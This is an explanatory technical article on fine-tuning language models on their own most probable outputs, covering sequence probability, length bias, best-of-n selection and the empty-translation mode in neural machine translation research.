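# Fine-tuning language models on their most probable outputs: when it helps and when it degrades them

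## Text probability and fine-tuning on selected outputs

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that assigns a probability to every possible text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the user normally sees one reply drawn at random, with more probable replies drawn more often. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers often get these examples from the model itself by generating many replies and keeping some of them.

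The effect of fine-tuning a model on its own selected replies therefore depends heavily on the selection rule. One rule that needs no human judge or answer key is to keep the replies to which the model gives the highest probability. This could improve the model, because a model trained on a lot of competent writing should give a competent reply more probability than a botched one, so the rule should filter out accidental mistakes. It could also make the model worse, because the most probable text of all is often useless. Some translation models, for example, give their highest probability to an empty translation, and fine-tuning on that would train them to output nothing. The same model can favor competent replies over botched ones and still give its highest probability to useless text, because of how the probability of a whole text is calculated.

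### Tokens, sampling and the mode

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of some tens of thousands of entries. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, by what probability theory calls the chain rule. For a prompt x and a reply y made of tokens y₁ to y_T:

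p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This product is the sequence probability. The vocabulary includes an end marker, and generation stops once the network produces it (Stahlberg, 2019, *Neural Machine Translation*). The network therefore assigns a probability to ending at every position, including the first, so the empty text is also a candidate.

Multiplying hundreds of token probabilities gives an awkwardly small number, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum is the text's log-probability, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For example, a token with probability 0.61 contributes about −0.5 nats.

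The model supplies only probabilities, so generating text requires a separate decoding rule. The simplest rule draws a token at random according to its probability, appends it to the text, computes the probabilities for the next token, and repeats until it draws the end marker. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call this ancestral sampling in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* and point out that it is equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution over texts.

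Ancestral sampling sometimes draws absurd tokens, because they keep a little probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text will then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the rest of the text has to continue from that mistake. Most systems therefore reshape the distribution before drawing. Some rules cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature reshapes the distribution without removing any tokens. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.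 Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it differs from the power distribution, which applies the same operation to the probabilities of whole texts.

As the temperature falls to zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding does not always produce the mode, which is the most probable text under the model for a given prompt. Suppose all texts are two tokens long, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable second token has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a text with probability 0.30, but the mode begins with B and has probability 0.36.

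Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. A width of 2 would have kept both A and B in the example and found the mode. Trying to output the mode is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, and beam search is the usual approximation. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, though it suits tasks such as translation and speech recognition, where the input mostly determines the output.

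The most probable reply can usually only be approximated. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient method is known, whereas computing the probability of a given reply is easy. This makes it appealing to sample a batch of replies and score them by probability.

### Entropy and the typical set

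Such a batch will almost never contain the mode when the texts are long. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step. The most probable seven-token sequence consists of seven such tokens, but its probability is only 0.45⁷, about 0.0037, or one draw in 270. (The paper gives 0.0023, which is 0.42⁷.) For 100 tokens, the most probable sequence would appear in roughly one draw in 10³⁵.

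A biased coin illustrates what sampling usually produces instead of the most probable sequence. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) consider 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. (The paper prints 0.08, which should be 0.08%.) Any particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails has a probability of about 0.000005, roughly 160 times smaller. But there are 38,760 such sequences, and together they account for 19% of the probability. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads account for 53%.

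The surprisal, or information content, of an outcome is its negative log-probability, measured here in nats, so less probable outcomes have higher surprisal. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of samples drawn from it. For this coin it is 0.61 nats per flip, or 12.2 nats for 20 flips. Any sequence with 14 heads has a surprisal of 12.2 nats, equal to the average, while all heads has only 7.1. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, estimate a language model's entropy by sampling texts and averaging their surprisals, since nobody can list every text the model might write.

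The typical set consists of the outcomes whose surprisal is close to the entropy. For the coin, that means sequences with about 70% heads. The cutoff for "close" is a choice, but it hardly matters for long sequences. Sequences with between 65% and 75% heads hold 53% of the probability at 20 flips and more than 99.9% at 1,000 flips. The all-heads sequence is the most probable one at any length, but its probability at 1,000 flips is about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) calls texts "over-typical" if their probability is abnormally high compared with the typical set, and "under-typical" if it is abnormally low.

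Words in a text depend on one another, unlike coin flips, and Meister and colleagues caution that the formal theory behind the typical set does not strictly apply to language models. The theory assumes a process that continues indefinitely with stable statistics, whereas a text ends. They treat the connection as a guide to intuition, which seems appropriate. However, the mode can itself be typical when the entropy is extremely low, as *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the whole answer to a question, most samples will be the mode.

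This arithmetic shows that a model's most probable long text is unlike nearly everything the model writes when sampled, but it doesn't show that the text is bad. Whether unusually probable texts are unusually good or poor depends on the model and task, and only experiments can settle it.

### Why summed log-probability favours short texts

Arithmetic alone biases the mode toward short replies. No token has a probability above 1, so each additional token either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. At 0.5 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a log probability of −50 and a 200-token reply has one of −100, so the shorter reply is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as probable. The longer reply scores no higher for containing a necessary step of an argument.

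The usual fix is length normalisation. The simplest form divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives both replies a score of −0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the more general formula used with beam search, which divides by the length raised to a power α between 0.6 and 1.0. At α = 0.6 the two replies score about −3.2 and −4.2, so the shorter one still scores higher, but by much less.

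Averaging can instead favor repetitive text. If the 100-token reply goes on to repeat one sentence for another 900 tokens, and each repeated token is so predictable that it lowers the total by only 0.01 nats, the total falls from −50 to −59 but the average rises from −0.5 to about −0.06. The looping text then has a much higher average than the original reply. Empty text under the sum and an endless loop under the average are both degenerate outputs, meaning that they score as highly probable but are useless. A description of a selection rule as "most probable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the score is a sum or an average.

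### Training on selected outputs

Best-of-n is the simplest of the procedures. It draws n replies to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Welleck and colleagues define it for any way of generating the replies and any scoring function. Best-of-n by itself does not change the model, and a larger n only makes the selection stricter.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains the model on the selected outputs. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on worked solutions, then had it write up to 100 new solutions per problem at temperature 0.7. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation. When several solutions used the same list of equations,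 they kept only one, so that the training set would contain different routes to an answer. They then went back to the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on the original solutions and the remaining new ones together.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some draws so that the rest follow a harder one. Keeping only the outputs that pass a pass-or-fail test fits this definition exactly, because the kept outputs are samples from the model conditioned on success, as *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) puts it. The term is also used more loosely. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, "rejection sampling fine-tuning" means drawing K replies to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one that scores best, which is best-of-n followed by training.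 In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call the procedure a standard method for training agents. In software repair, it amounts to discarding the runs whose patch fails the project's tests.

Expert iteration repeats the cycle. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, devised it for the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. A slow tree search, the expert, finds a strong move in each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round. For language models, sampling and filtering usually replace the tree search. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, generate solutions, filter them by correctness, fine-tune and repeat. They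 describe rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a single round of this process.

Methods that fine-tune in rounds differ in which model they sample from and which they train. Usually, each round samples from the model the last round produced and trains that same model further. For example, each round of *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which shortens mathematical proofs, draws four simplifications of every proof, uses the proof checker Lean to find the shortest correct version, and fine-tunes the current model on those that cut the length by at least a fifth. Singh and colleagues also sample from the latest model but start training again from the original base model each time, to limit how far it drifts. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which translates program specifications into formal ones, the first two of three rounds sample from the same model, and only the last samples from a model trained on the data collected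 in those two.

### The model's own probability and outside checks

None of these procedures specifies which score to use. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) gives a reward model and the language model's own likelihood as two example criteria for best-of-n. A reward model is a separate network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Like a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker, it brings in outside judgement, which the language model's own likelihood does not.

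Suppose a model gives one of two replies to a question, a wrong one with probability 0.6 and a right one with probability 0.4, and we sample eight replies. If we select the reply the model finds most probable, we keep the wrong one whenever it appears, which is more than 99.9% of the time. If we select with an answer key instead, we keep the right one whenever it appears, which is about 98% of the time. Fine-tuning on the selected replies will then push the model in opposite directions, even if the two runs are otherwise identical and the procedure has the same name. If the two probabilities were swapped, the two selection methods would agree almost perfectly and the key would be unnecessary.

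Huang and colleagues describe a method that samples N replies per prompt, keeps the one with the highest log-probability under the base model, and fine-tunes on the kept replies. They use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model toward replies it already scores highly. This kind of self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, but it may help because a model may have knowledge that a single random draw often misses, and its probabilities may point to that knowledge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in advance whether the probabilities do so.

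Probability is one of several scores that can be computed from the model alone. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls such scores intrinsic rewards and separates them from external ones. Its intrinsic rewards include the model's certainty about a reply and the agreement among several replies to the same prompt. Its certainty scores include the raw product of token probabilities and the length-averaged log-probability, which can rank the same replies differently because of the length effects described above.

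The difference between inside and outside scores grows when fine-tuning is repeated. Scores from an answer key stay the same in every round. If the current model does the scoring, each round of fine-tuning also shifts the next round's scores in favour of the kinds of outputs kept in the last round. Huang and colleagues avoid this by defining the score with the fixed base model, so the target stays the same as the trained model changes.

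## The most probable of all texts and the most probable of a few samples

A highly probable text can be very strange. In a 2024 comment thread on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter gave the opening "Once upon a time, there was a" to davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. A normal 32-token continuation had a log-probability of −35.3, while a run of "a a a" had −23.5. The difference of 11.8 nats makes the run about 130,000 (e^11.8) times as probable.

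The run probably scores well because each further "a" adds little surprisal, whereas each token of the normal continuation adds about 1.1 nats.

Neither text is likely to turn up in a random sample. The run has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or one draw in 16 billion, and the normal continuation has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. But there are vastly more normal continuations than runs of "a".

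### Counting the odd texts

A counting argument in the thread uses round numbers close to these. Suppose there are 10⁴ odd texts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, and about 10¹⁶ normal texts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ each. Each odd text is a million times as probable as any normal one, but together the odd texts account for only 10⁴ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁶ of the probability, and the normal texts account for the rest. Random sampling therefore yields an odd text about once in a million draws, even though the 10,000 most probable texts are all odd.

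The other participant objected that the model rarely produces odd texts when it writes at random, so they should hardly matter to someone who trains on its outputs. The two came to distinguish the k most probable of all texts from the most probable k percent of a sample, and each had been right about one of these selection rules. Suppose one in a million of the model's texts is odd, and a developer draws a million texts and keeps the most probable 1%. On average, one of the 10,000 remaining texts is odd, which is 100 times the original rate but still rare. In general, keeping the top k percent can multiply the share of odd texts by at most 100/k.

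Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, make a similar counting argument about training data. They imagine a model that has perfectly learned the distribution of noisy data. With probability ε, one of 10 bad texts, chosen at random, replaces a good one. If there are G equally likely good texts, each has probability (1 − ε)/G, and each bad text has probability ε/10. With 20 good translations of a short sentence, a bad text becomes the mode only if ε exceeds 1/3. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, ε only has to exceed 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were noise, the mode would be a bad abstract, yet someone sampling from the model would see a bad abstract only about once in a trillion draws.

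A bad mode therefore doesn't prove that a model is badly trained, although Yoshida and colleagues don't suggest that existing models fit their data perfectly. An open-ended request has many acceptable replies, and the probability is spread so thinly over them that a rare error can be more probable than any one of them if it takes the same form each time.

Yoshida and colleagues also give an example where the mode is better than the samples. Suppose the good texts are 100-word stories, all equally likely, and each word independently has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling mistake. A random sample has 10 mistakes on average, and the chance of none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 0.1¹⁰⁰.) But since each word is more likely to be right than wrong, the most probable story has no mistakes. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples would cut the average from 10 mistakes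 to about 4. Selecting by probability removes mistakes that can happen in many different ways, because each one is improbable, but it may not remove mistakes that take the same few forms every time.

### Best-of-n as the largest of n draws

Best-of-n by probability picks the most probable text from only the n texts sampled from the model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses how best-of-n behaves for any score. It arranges all possible texts from lowest to highest score along a segment from 0 to 1, giving each text a length equal to its probability. Sampling a text is then the same as picking a random point on the segment, and best-of-n amounts to picking n random points and keeping the rightmost.

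Statisticians call the largest of n draws an order statistic. It falls below a position τ when all n draws do, which happens with probability τⁿ. If a text's stretch runs from a to b, best-of-n therefore returns that text with probability bⁿ − aⁿ.

When the score is log-probability, the odd texts take up the last stretch of the segment, from 1 − ε to 1, where ε is their total probability. Best-of-n returns a normal text only if every point falls before 1 − ε. The chance of keeping an odd text is therefore

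1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 10⁻⁶, this chance is 0.00005 at n = 50, or one prompt in 20,000. It is 0.001 at n = 1,000, which Beirami and colleagues treat as about the most that people use, and 63% at n = one million. For n well below a million, the chance is roughly nε.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the same distribution in a form that shows which texts become more likely. If each individual text is very improbable, best-of-n multiplies a text's probability by about nQⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the fraction of samples that score lower. At n = 50, roughly the top 8% of texts become more likely and the rest become less likely. The multiplier is close to 50 for the highest-scoring texts, while a text in the middle of the ranking becomes about ten trillion times less likely. Gui and colleagues also show that the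 kept text scores higher than a fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 98% for n = 50. Best-of-50 is therefore much closer to keeping the top 2% of samples than to finding the mode.

The two-class example gives all normal texts the same probability. In a real model their probabilities differ, and best-of-50 is almost entirely a choice among them. This can help. Huang and colleagues found that the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding on reasoning tasks. But a real model also produces texts that are somewhat too short or repetitive. These are more common than pure runs of "a", so selection could start to favour them at a much smaller n than it would those runs.

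Huang and colleagues' theory concerns a more extreme case, in which N and the number of prompts grow without limit. Their procedure of fine-tuning on the most probable of N replies then converges to a model that outputs the mode. In the LessWrong example, that model would write an odd text every time. An experiment with N = 50 gives little evidence about whether that limit is good or bad.

### How far one round can move the model

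The KL divergence also measures the strength of the selection. It is the average, over texts from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which gives 2.9 nats at n = 50, is only an upper bound.

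Moving all of the model's probability to the odd texts would take much more. Their total probability would have to rise from 10⁻⁶ to 1, a factor of a million, whose natural logarithm is 13.8. The bound reaches 13.8 nats only when n is about 2.7 million.

The bound can be very loose when the model has only a few possible replies. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. For any n, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which would put it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. If a model already answers "Paris" 95% of the time, selecting the most probable sample can move it at most 0.05 nats.

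For long texts the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent samples are identical. In the thread's example, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so at n = 50 the gap is less than 10⁻¹² nats.

The number of samples best-of-n needs to shift a model also grows exponentially with the length of the text. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the simpler bound log n, under which a shift of δ nats per token over m tokens requires at least e^(mδ) samples. A shift of 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens totals 50 nats, which requires at least about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

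However, a small KL divergence does not by itself rule out a large increase in odd texts. A model 2.9 nats from the original could in principle put about a quarter of its probability on them. Best-of-50 puts only 0.005% on them because it cannot multiply any text's probability by more than 50. This stronger limit holds for any score, including a bad one. It follows from the formula for best-of-n in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n.

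A power distribution has no such limit. Huang and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning that rewards log-probability and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the base model. The exact solution is a power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1 means squaring every text's probability and rescaling. In the thread's example, the squared probabilities add up to 10⁻¹⁶ for both the odd texts (10⁴ × 10⁻²⁰) and the normal ones (10¹⁶ × 10⁻³²), so half of the new model's outputs would be odd. The new model's KL divergence from the original is 6.2 nats. Best-of-n with n of about 1,360 has the same divergence but returns an odd text only 0.14% of the time.

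Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning approach each other when each step of the model depends on a fixed amount of context and rewards add up over neighbouring steps. Their result concerns the divergence per token as the text becomes infinitely long, so the two methods can still treat a rare group of texts very differently at ordinary lengths.

### Repeated rounds

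Repeating the procedure removes the protection of a small n. The best of 50 texts, each of which was the best of 50, is the best of 2,500. Sessa and colleagues give the general rule that M rounds of best-of-N, each applied to the distribution from the previous round, are equivalent to a single best-of-N^M on the original model. They use this to get the benefits of a large N with less computation, by repeatedly training a model to imitate the best of two samples.

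For expert iteration with probability as the score, the rule means that after t rounds the chance of an odd text is

1 − (1 − ε)^(n^t)

The table shows the results for ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 50.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Share of odd texts | Bound on KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 50 | 0.005% | 2.9 nats |
| 2 | best of 2,500 | 0.25% | 6.8 nats |
| 3 | best of 125,000 | 12% | 10.7 nats |
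| 4 | best of 6.25 million | 99.8% | 14.6 nats |

A developer who checked the model after two rounds would find one odd text in 400 and might reasonably continue. After two more rounds, almost every output would be odd. The four rounds would use a total of 200 samples per prompt, while a single selection of the same strength would need 6.25 million.

The values of n and ε affect only the timing. With n = 2, the odd texts would first make up more than half of all outputs in the 20th round. If they started with a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, best-of-50 would bring them to 5% of outputs in the first round and 92% in the second.

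These figures are hypothetical. They assume that the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of the selected data exactly, and that the odd texts keep ranking first. The second assumption follows from the first, even if the current model scores the texts, because best-of-n multiplies the probability of higher-ranked texts by larger factors and so preserves their order. If the fixed base model scores the texts, as in the method of Huang and colleagues, the order stays the same however well the new model fits.

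The assumption of an exact fit is much harder to defend. In the first round, only one selected example in 20,000 is odd, so a training set built from 5,000 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none. The probability of "a a a" after training then depends on how the model generalises from normal examples, which the formula cannot predict. Training might push it toward zero, or the model might learn a preference for predictable wording that extends to loops and raises the probability faster than in the table.

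Models trained to imitate best-of-N have also done so imperfectly in experiments. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, trained a model to imitate best-of-N when writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the score. It came close to best-of-N but did not match it. Sessa and colleagues tested several training objectives on news summaries with N = 8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the selected summaries raised the reward less than an objective that also trained on the model's own current outputs. Weaker imitation would delay the takeover by odd texts if it affected them in the same way as other texts, but neither experiment used the model's own probability as the score.

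The formula also depends on who or what ranks the samples. If an outside check ranked the odd texts last, best-of-50 would return one only when all 50 samples were odd. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the chance of that is 10⁻³⁰⁰, and further rounds would make it smaller.

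## Machine translation and the empty output

Much of the early evidence against using a model's most probable output comes from machine translation. Before neural networks became standard, most systems were statistical. They assembled a translation from a large table of phrase pairs and scored it with several separate models. A wider beam usually improved the translations because it found higher-scoring ones, which tended to be better, though the gains shrank as the beam grew.

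In neural systems, by contrast, widening the beam eventually lowered translation quality in almost every case that Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, even though wider beams find more probable translations. They ran the University of Edinburgh's neural systems from a 2016 translation competition on eight language pairs with increasingly wide beams. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Quality peaked at a beam width of 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian.

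Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and raised the best score for five of the eight language pairs, but quality still fell at larger widths. Researchers came to call this decline the beam search curse.

One possible explanation was that the most probable translations were bad, which researchers call a model error. The other was that they were good, but even a wide beam missed them and returned something worse, which is a search error. Only a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation can distinguish the two.

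### Exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that finds a translation model's most probable output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible translations of 20 tokens, which is too many to check one by one. Their method rules out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

The exact search starts with ordinary beam search, which supplies one complete translation and its log-probability, say −12. The mode must score at least that well. A depth-first search then builds translations token by token, following one branch as far as it can before it backs up and tries the next. Whenever the total log-probability of a partial translation drops below −12, the search abandons it and all its continuations. This is safe because adding tokens can't raise the total. If the search completes a translation that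 scores −9, that becomes the new cutoff. When no branches remain, the best translation found so far is the mode.

A higher cutoff leaves fewer partial translations to search. The probabilities of all partial translations of a given length add up to at most 1, so no more than e⁹, or about 8,100, of them can score above −9. With a cutoff of −50, the limit would be 5 × 10²¹. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore try the end marker first at every position. At the first position, this gives the empty translation, which often sets a high cutoff immediately.

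They ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of WMT15, a standard English-German news test set from 2015. The model was the smaller "base" version of the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
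| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search with a beam of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam of 10 and still failed to find the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

Beam search misses the empty translation because that translation is complete after one step and is compared with others that are still only one token long. If the end marker has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at that point, ten other tokens can easily outrank it, and a beam of 10 drops it. The surviving translations fall below its score only later, as each new token lowers their total log-probability.

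Other network designs had the same problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network and 41.2% with a convolutional one. A larger, heavily tuned Transformer had the best BLEU score of the four models and the fewest empty modes, but its mode was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences. With the base Transformer, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence above 40 tokens.

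Stahlberg and Byrne then ruled out the empty translation by requiring outputs longer than a quarter of the source. This removed the high cutoff and made the search much slower, so they used only 73% of the test set. The most probable translations were still too short, with a cluster between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. The empty translation was therefore the extreme case of a general bias towards short outputs.

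With its length fixed to a sensible value, the most probable translation was about as good as the one from beam search. On the 48% of sentences where this test was feasible, a beam of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU and unconstrained exact search scored 27.2. Exact search scored 37.0 when it had to match the length of the beam's translation and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human reference. The drop in this experiment therefore came from letting exact search choose among translations of different lengths.

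Length normalisation did not fully fix the problem. The translation with the best average log-probability had about the right length and scored 36.4 BLEU, far above 27.2 but still below plain beam search with a beam of 10. To find it, Stahlberg and Byrne had to use a separate cutoff for each length, because an average can rise as a translation grows and the simple pruning rule no longer works. They concluded that neural translation worked only because beam search made enough search errors, which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

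### Why the empty translation scores so well

A shorter text has fewer factors in its probability, but this alone does not explain why the most probable translation would be empty. The empty translation has a single factor, the probability of the end marker in first position, which could be small enough to outweigh the advantage of having fewer factors. Training should make it small, because cleaned training data contain no empty translations.

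Older statistical systems had explicit safeguards against empty outputs. Some chose how many words to produce for each source word, so they had to decide separately to drop every word. Others could stop only once they had translated every phrase. Neural networks have to learn when to stop, and they can. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) describe an earlier network with a unit that counted down while reading the source and back up while writing. The probability of the end marker jumped when the count returned to about zero. They asked why the end marker still had so much probability at the start of the output.

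With a beam size of 512, Transformers trained to translate between German and English produced empty outputs for about 52% of test sentences in the two directions. The rate was 1% to 3% for Transformers trained to translate between Chinese and Japanese. Each direction was tested on 200 sentences.

One cause they found was label smoothing, a common training technique meant to prevent overconfidence. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1, while label smoothing, at their setting, pushes it towards 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. For German to English, this lowered the average log-probability of the human reference from −0.40 to −0.51 nats per token, so the typical token's probability fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

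A loss of 0.11 nats is minor for one token, but it adds up over a whole translation. Label smoothing lowers the score of a 20-token reference from about −8.0 to −10.2, while the score of the empty translation falls only from −8.94 to −9.41. The empty translation therefore becomes more probable than the reference, even though both have become less probable. At these averages, the length at which the empty translation overtakes the reference falls from about 22 tokens to 18.

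Training without label smoothing reduced the share of empty outputs for German-to-English translation only from 52.5% to 43%. The model trained this way still assigned the end marker over 100 million times the probability of the least likely token in first position, although the end marker had never occurred there in training.

Shi and colleagues traced this to the use of the same end marker for sentences of every length. The network scores a token by comparing a vector for the current position with a fixed vector for that token. The end marker's vector has to score well at the end of short, medium and long sentences, which also raises its score somewhat at the start, where choosing it produces an empty output. They expected a stronger effect where the length of a translation is harder to predict from the source. To test this, they removed English-German training pairs whose target length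 was less common for their source length. Keeping the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length cut empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping 50% cut them to 1%.

They then gave every target length its own end marker, 512 in all, and let the decoder stop only when the marker matched the current length. The log-probability of an empty German-to-English translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. For English-to-German, the share fell to 2%.

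This fixed the empty outputs but not the wider bias toward short ones. With a beam of 512, German-to-English outputs were still only 74% as long as the references, and English-to-German outputs were 86% as long. The Chinese-Japanese systems had almost no empty outputs from the start, but their outputs were still only about 77% of the reference length. A developer who checked only for empty outputs would miss this shortening.

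### What the models produce when sampled

All these experiments evaluated models by their exact or approximate most probable outputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that this is a poor way to judge a probability distribution. As with the biased coin, the most probable output can be unlike typical samples, so it can be short even when the model doesn't underestimate the average length.

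They trained Transformers to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. The German systems had about 5.9 million sentence pairs, while the Nepali and Sinhala systems had very little data. They trained without label smoothing and drew 1,000 samples for each input by ancestral sampling, with no temperature adjustment or cutoff. Some inputs came from a held-out part of the training data and others from separate test sets.

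The output of beam search was rare among samples. On the test sets, it appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 44.3% to 49.3% of inputs in the two German-English directions, and for only 4.8% to 8.4% in the low-resource directions. On the held-out data, which resembled the training data more closely, it appeared for 54.3% to 92.2% of inputs. A text with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so a beam output that never appeared was probably less likely than that.

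The samples were also very diverse. The distinct translations among 1,000 samples together accounted for an average of only 7% to 9% of the total probability for German and English test sentences, and less than 1% for the low-resource pairs. In four of the six directions, all 1,000 samples were different for more than half of the test inputs.

The empty translation appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of test inputs, depending on the translation direction. For those inputs, it appeared 1.2 times on average. Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search on their own models, but they accepted that the empty translation might often be the mode. Their counts are consistent with the scores that Shi and colleagues measured. A log-probability of −8.94 means one empty output in about 7,600 draws, or a 12% chance of seeing at least one in 1,000.

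To test whether the distribution as a whole was sound, Eikema and Aziz compared human references, random samples and beam search outputs for the held-out sentences. They looked at length, single words, adjacent word pairs, and ordered word pairs that need not be adjacent. Average sample lengths overlapped considerably with those of the references, while beam outputs were usually shorter. The references' word statistics generally matched the training data best, followed by those of the samples and then the beam outputs. By these measures, the models had learned the data reasonably well, and beam search introduced part of the bias.

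Even when samples match the statistics of the data, an individual sample may be a poor translation. Eikema and Aziz scored quality with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. On English-to-German test sentences, single samples averaged 20.5 and beam search averaged 34.9. There was no gap for English to Sinhala, where beam search also did poorly. Using the reference to choose the best of 30 samples raised the English-to-German score to 35.7, slightly above beam search. The samples included good translations, but finding them without a reference requires another rule, and Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk selection.

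### A wrong model or a poor summary of a good one

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty mode as evidence that the model fails to represent whether a translation conveys the source. Eikema and Aziz argued that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary". The two papers largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what a translation model has to get right.

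A model whose training data contains no empty translations should give them almost no probability, so a probability of one in 7,600 is an error, but its effect on the training loss is tiny. Moving all of that probability to other translations would raise the log-probability of each by only 0.00013 nats, compared with a loss of about 8 nats for a 20-token reference. Ordinary training therefore does very little to remove the empty translation, and a model accurate enough to sample from can still wrongly have it as the mode.

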